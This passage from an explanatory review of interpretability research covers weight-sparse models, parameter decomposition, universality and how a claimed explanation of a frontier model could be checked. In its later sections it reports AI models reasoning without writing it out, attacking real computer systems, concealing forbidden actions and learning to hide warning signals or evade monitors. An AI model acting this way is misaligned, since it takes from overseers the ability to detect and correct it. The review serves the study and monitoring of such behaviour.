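| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

VPD was at or near chance on the two larger models, and counting only its most important activations didn't help. Cao and colleagues suggest that VPD learns too little from the final predictions, which are many layers away from the matrix. ASPD instead learns to reproduce the matrix's own output. It also trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, and each of the autoencoder's features switches one component on or off, so every component is tied to a concept.

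The researchers were testing a competing method against their own, and they applied it to single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model at once. But Yan and colleagues also had trouble with VPD on a single GPT-2 matrix, where it never predicted well enough for them to compare circuits.

ASPD scores better, but its components are less closely tied to the original weights. Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's requirements on how the components relate to the original weights and on what happens when a researcher removes them in different combinations, after finding that these requirements had mixed or harmful effects. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach. ASPD's components can therefore reproduce what a matrix does on typical text without fully describing the matrix.

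But ASPD has helped researchers find known mechanisms. Cao and colleagues trained it on all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the parts that earlier researchers had identified in the IOI task. In one head that continues repeated sequences, they found a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's usual attention pattern.

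### Old model or new model

| Method | What ties the result to the old model | What a person reads | Largest model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Learned translations before every block | A new model | 4 layers |
| Sparse attention | Similar prediction error, and a loss that keeps predictions close | A new model that grew out of the old one | 7 billion parameters |
| SWD | Matching outputs of each matrix | An approximation of the old model, or a new one after fine-tuning | 124 million parameters, or one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model |
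| VPD | Components and leftover that add up to the old weights | The old model, with some of its ability missing | 67 million parameters |

A similar prediction error is the weakest of these ties. Suppose the old model gives the right next token a probability of 90% in one sentence and 50% in another, and the new model gives it 50% in the first and 90% in the second. Their average errors are the same, although their predictions differ on both sentences. Comparing the predictions token by token, as the KL losses for bridges do, would reveal the difference. But even identical predictions would not show that the two models compute them in the same way.

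Requiring the components to add up to the old weights is a stricter condition, but it isn't enough either, since both splits of the doubling matrix meet it exactly. The splits differ in which components the model needs on real inputs, and VPD's estimate of that depends on the quality of its removal tests. In a post about the work, Bushnaq and colleagues report that adversarial removals seemed important for identifying the components that mattered. They think this casts some doubt on circuits found by other methods without such a test.

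## Judging what a sparse model shows about a dense one

A dense model costs far less to run than a weight-sparse model of the same ability, so researchers train sparse models mainly to learn about dense ones. What they learn can rest on any of four claims:

1. Sparse and dense models behave alike.
2. They use the same algorithms.
3. Patterns of connection found in small models, called motifs, recur in large ones.
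4. Researchers could explain a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) in this way.

Two models can behave alike but compute differently, and a motif from a sparse model can recur in a dense one that remains mostly unexplained. Claims about shared behavior, shared computation, recurring motifs and how much of the dense model is explained therefore each need their own evidence.

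### Similar errors on the same tokens

Gao and colleagues measured the prediction errors of sparse and dense models on individual tokens. The errors correlated strongly, so tokens that were hard for a dense model were mostly hard for a sparse one too. The correlation was about as high as between two dense models trained from different random weights. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that the two kinds of model behave similarly, and also cite it as some evidence that their circuits are alike.

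The result supports the claim about behaviour, at least for small models of Python code. It is weak evidence about circuits, because the text itself determines much of a token's difficulty. After "for i", almost any model trained on Python predicts "in", and no model can reliably guess the name of a new function. In simplified form,

error on a token = difficulty of the token + the model's own deviation

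Suppose difficulty has a variance of 4 across tokens and each model's deviation has a variance of 0.5. If the two models' deviations are unrelated, their errors correlate at 4/4.5, or 0.89. If the models share half the variance of their deviations, the correlation rises only to 4.25/4.5, or 0.94. To detect shared deviations, researchers would have to estimate each token's difficulty from other models, subtract it from both models' errors, and correlate what remains.

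Different rules can also produce nearly identical errors. Suppose one model closes a string by copying the quotation mark that opened it, while another copies the latest quotation mark, single or double. They disagree only on strings such as "it's late", which contain an apostrophe. If one string in 200 contains an apostrophe, the models agree on 99.5% of strings. The difference would barely affect an average over a whole text, but it matters for predicting what a model does with an unusual string.

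The comparison with two dense models is also limited. If those two use different algorithms, a sparse model can resemble one of them as closely as they resemble each other without sharing its algorithm.

### Shared quantities and different steps

Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to predict errors on long nested lists, and dense models made those errors too. This is better evidence of a shared algorithm because the prediction came from a mechanism, although dense models could make the errors for other reasons. Gao and colleagues also predicted that a stray bracket in a comment would cause an error, but they report transfer to dense models only for long lists. The stray bracket would be a more telling test, because a dense model that averages opening brackets should then close a flat list with "]]", whereas a model that merely handles distant tokens badly should not.

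In the bridge experiments described earlier, pushing a dense model along a direction taken from a sparse one made it more likely to close a string with the wrong quotation mark. The bridged sparse model's circuit for this task resembled that of a sparse model trained alone, so bridging did not lead to an obviously different solution. However, any model that closes strings correctly has to carry the quote type from the start of the string to the end, so changing that information should change the answer whichever heads and neurons carry it.

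These results suggest that sparse and dense models track some of the same quantities, but don't establish that the models take the same steps. One reason for doubt is that the sparse-attention version of GPT-2 that Draye and colleagues trained predicted text almost as well as the original but shared few of its important edges.

Even a simplified model built directly from the original can mislead. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The models had to predict which type of bracket to close. They were always right on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, almost always right on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on sequences nested more deeply than any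 in training.

The researchers then simplified the second attention layer in three ways and left the rest of each model alone. They reduced the keys and queries to a few dimensions, replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical values, or made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar ones it often disagreed with the original, which still answered almost perfectly. The single-token version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original.

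A stand-in can therefore make the original look less or more capable than it is. For the first two simplifications, the researchers used 1,000 training sequences to calculate which dimensions or typical values to keep. A dimension that hardly varies in such a sample can still matter on other inputs.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predicted the next character of Java code, when tested on deeper nesting or on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps seemed larger for predictions that depend on using one feature precisely, and smaller where several nearby clues indicate the answer. Most of Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks, such as closing brackets or tracking a variable's type, are of the first kind. A weight-sparse model trained alone is also much less closely tied to any dense model than these simplified versions were to their originals. Agreement on ordinary Python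 code is therefore a poor guide to agreement on unusual code.

### Whether motifs recur in other models

The claim that motifs recur is a form of the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. A separately trained sparse model is informative about dense models only if some form of this hypothesis holds. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls universality a fundamental premise of the field and argues that without it, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed, since every network could have its own procedure for the same task. That goes too far, because researchers could still study one important model directly, and a bridge ties a sparse model to one particular dense model.

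Some motifs recur in both sparse and dense models. The circuit that tracks a variable's type in Gao and colleagues' sparse model has the same two-step form as the induction circuit in dense models, as described earlier. Friedman and colleagues' bracket models, which were dense and trained only on brackets, provide another example. Their first layer attended broadly to compute the nesting depth, and their second layer used the depth to find the latest bracket still open. The sparse Python model also attends broadly to estimate depth and then uses the estimate as a query, but only to check whether the depth passes a threshold.

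Two 2026 papers suggest that only some aspects of circuits recur across models. *What, Where, and How* compared two code models on two languages. The same concepts had their own circuitry in both models, though which concepts these were depended on the task. The models differed in the depth at which they processed a concept and in how their circuits built up over the layers. The paper concludes that universality is "a property of content, not of computational organisation". With only two models, the comparison can't show whether the differences came from the training text, the architecture or the random starting weights.

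*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared models trained from different random starts, from a two-layer transformer up to Pythia-70m, and reports that they learned the same features up to a rotation of the residual stream. For example, two features might lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model and along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) in another. The first feature's directions in the two models have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, but rotating the second model's stream by 45 degrees makes both features match exactly. With just two perpendicular features, some rotation or reflection always produces a match, so the comparison is informative only with many features, and only if researchers test the rotation on features or text they did not use to find it.

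According to the same paper, methods that work on activations should transfer between models better than methods that work on weights, once researchers correct for the rotation. Weight-sparse circuits consist of weights, so a researcher can't take the nine edges of the quote circuit and look for the same nine numbers in a dense model. A bridge partly solves this problem by learning the translation, but only for the one dense model it was trained with.

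A motif also becomes less informative as its description becomes more general. "A head copies information from an earlier token" is probably true of every capable transformer, since attention is the only way to move information between tokens. "A head averages opening brackets and a later head applies a threshold" is specific enough to predict mistakes, but it may be rare. A fair test would be to describe the motif before looking at the larger model, count how often it occurs there, and compare that count with the counts for arbitrary motifs of the same size. The two 2026 papers compare models of limited size, so neither tests whether motifs recur in a frontier model.

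### Scale, cost and goals

Gao and colleagues rule out the most direct version of the fourth claim, writing that it will be infeasible to use their method to interpret a frontier model fully or to train an interpretable one from scratch. Because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, as described earlier, matching a dense model trained in a day would take between about three months and almost three years on the same hardware.

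Size is as much of a problem, because sparse models are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, 3,500 times as many as a sparse model with 50 million nonzero weights, and today's frontier models are far more capable than GPT-3. The comparison is rough, since a sparse model may need fewer nonzero weights than a dense one to reach the same ability.

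Larger circuits may also be harder to define. When Gao and colleagues announced their results on the AI Alignment Forum in November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, asked how the method would scale. He noted that circuitry for "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions" presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

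Besides the number of parts, finding suitable prompts is also a difficulty. The pruning search needs pairs of prompts with opposite correct answers, and in the quote task the prompts differ by one token. A goal such as pleasing the user could affect thousands of decisions, and no single token switches it on or off. Prompts that seem to test a goal may also test something simpler, such as whether the model recognises a kind of request. The search would then return a circuit for recognising that kind of request.

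Gao and colleagues mention a more pessimistic possibility, that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, larger sparse models would not help, and neither would any other method that aims at a complete explanation. The small models can't settle this, because the tasks researchers have explained in them were chosen for their simplicity.

Estimates of how much researchers understand about neural networks vary with what people count. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, at most 15% of a sparse model's nonzero weights had reliable rules. In the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of frontier models. Hilton was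 responding to Cammarata, who argues that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters, so researchers can study dense networks directly. The two views are partly compatible, because knowing what one neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how billions of weights work together.

### What the proponents plan to do

Gao and colleagues hope to train a series of interpretable models, up to about the capability of GPT-3, and to use them as model organisms, as biologists use fruit flies to learn about other animals. They don't propose to replace frontier models with sparse ones. By listing the motifs behind more complex reasoning, they would learn what to look for in frontier models. If bridges connected these sparse models to dense ones, researchers could also use them to study superposition and interference weights. In its announcement, OpenAI calls the work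 "a very ambitious bet" and says that the results so far don't guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao describes a first step, an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model. Gao expects that studying it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Even a method that can't be applied to frontier models could then be useful, because it would reveal regularities that methods that need less compute could exploit. This plan depends heavily on the same motifs recurring in models of different sizes and in both sparse and dense models.

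The narrower plan is to train a bridged sparse model only on text about one important matter, such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. Gao and colleagues think such a model could support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The plan doesn't depend on universality, because the bridge ties the explanation to the dense model in question. But Friedman and colleagues' results are a particular concern here. A bridge trained on 10,000 examples of refusal may follow the dense model closely on similar requests but poorly on cleverly disguised ones, and a safety case has to cover those too. For deception, researchers would also need examples in which the model really deceives, and these may be rare or look different from the ones they can construct.

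Sparse models can also serve as testbeds for other methods, the use that requires the least from them. Researchers rarely know the true units of a dense model, so they can't easily check whether a method has found them. *Sparse Transformer* has an activation-sparse model whose units are known. A transcoder trained on one of the model's layers came closer to the true neurons than a sparse autoencoder did, and had about a quarter of the reconstruction error (0.010 against 0.038). *Sparse Transformer* reports the same ranking with 4 or 16 active features instead of 8, and with two other types of autoencoder.

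A testbed is useful even if dense models work differently, because a method that can't recover known units from a small, clean model probably shouldn't be trusted much on a large, messy one. Success is less informative, because the method may work only when units are as distinct as those in the testbed. Researchers could also test circuit searches on weight-sparse models, although the true circuit there is less certain than the neurons are in *Sparse Transformer*.

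### Complete explanations or useful tools

Other interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safe development of advanced AI. The team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and measures progress by experiment.

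Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim used to be a full account of a network's mechanisms, built by splitting the network into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. It now gives priority to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of detail.

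One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that there are more incidents to investigate, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was computing when it acted, and they can't wait for a complete theory. Lindsey writes that the team has recently invested heavily in such investigations. Lindsey also thinks the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activations.

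Leo Gao argues for complete explanations partly because advanced systems will probably differ from today's, and a developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it stops working. Gao compares mechanistic understanding to using a debugger instead of print statements, which reveal a little at a time and can mislead. One commenter on Gao's post adds that optimising against a warning signal encourages the model to hide it, whereas understanding the cause would let developers correct the problem at its source. This commenter would judge ambitious research by whether it could succeed with ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI.

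Another commenter argues that people can't completely understand AI systems, because the systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Some parts of a model can also compensate when a researcher removes others. The commenter argues that if the goal is reduced to explanations more robust than today's, it is no longer clear how it differs from practical work.

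The disagreement is partly about how much time there is. If dangerous behaviour is already occurring, a monitor that catches most cases next year is more useful than a theory that may arrive in ten years, though the theory may be more useful if future models learn to evade monitors. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 reply to both posts, argues that each side is right about something important and misses something else. Barez and colleagues warn that partial explanations can create false confidence. Complete explanations aren't yet a safer alternative, since Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures available.

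### What a report on a frontier model would have to show

Suppose a company published an explanation of one behaviour of a frontier model, based on a sparse model. To judge whether the explanation holds for the frontier model, a reader would need the following:

1. A statement of which behaviour and which kinds of input the explanation covers, written before the tests.
2. A token-by-token comparison of the two models' predictions on those inputs, including their mistakes. The comparison should include an unrelated dense model, to show how much agreement comes from the text alone.
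3. Predictions about the frontier model on inputs unlike those used to train the sparse model or its bridges. Some should be inputs on which a plausible rival explanation predicts something else.
4. Changes made inside the frontier model itself, at the places the explanation identifies. Random changes of the same size should have much less effect.
5. The amount left unexplained, measured by how much worse the frontier model performs the behaviour when researchers replace everything outside the explanation with values from unrelated text.
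6. Results from several sparse models trained from different random starts, to show which parts of the explanation depend on chance.
7. For a claim that something is absent, such as a circuit for deception, a test on a model of similar size in which other researchers have deliberately planted one. If the method misses the planted circuit, finding nothing in the frontier model is not evidence that nothing is there.
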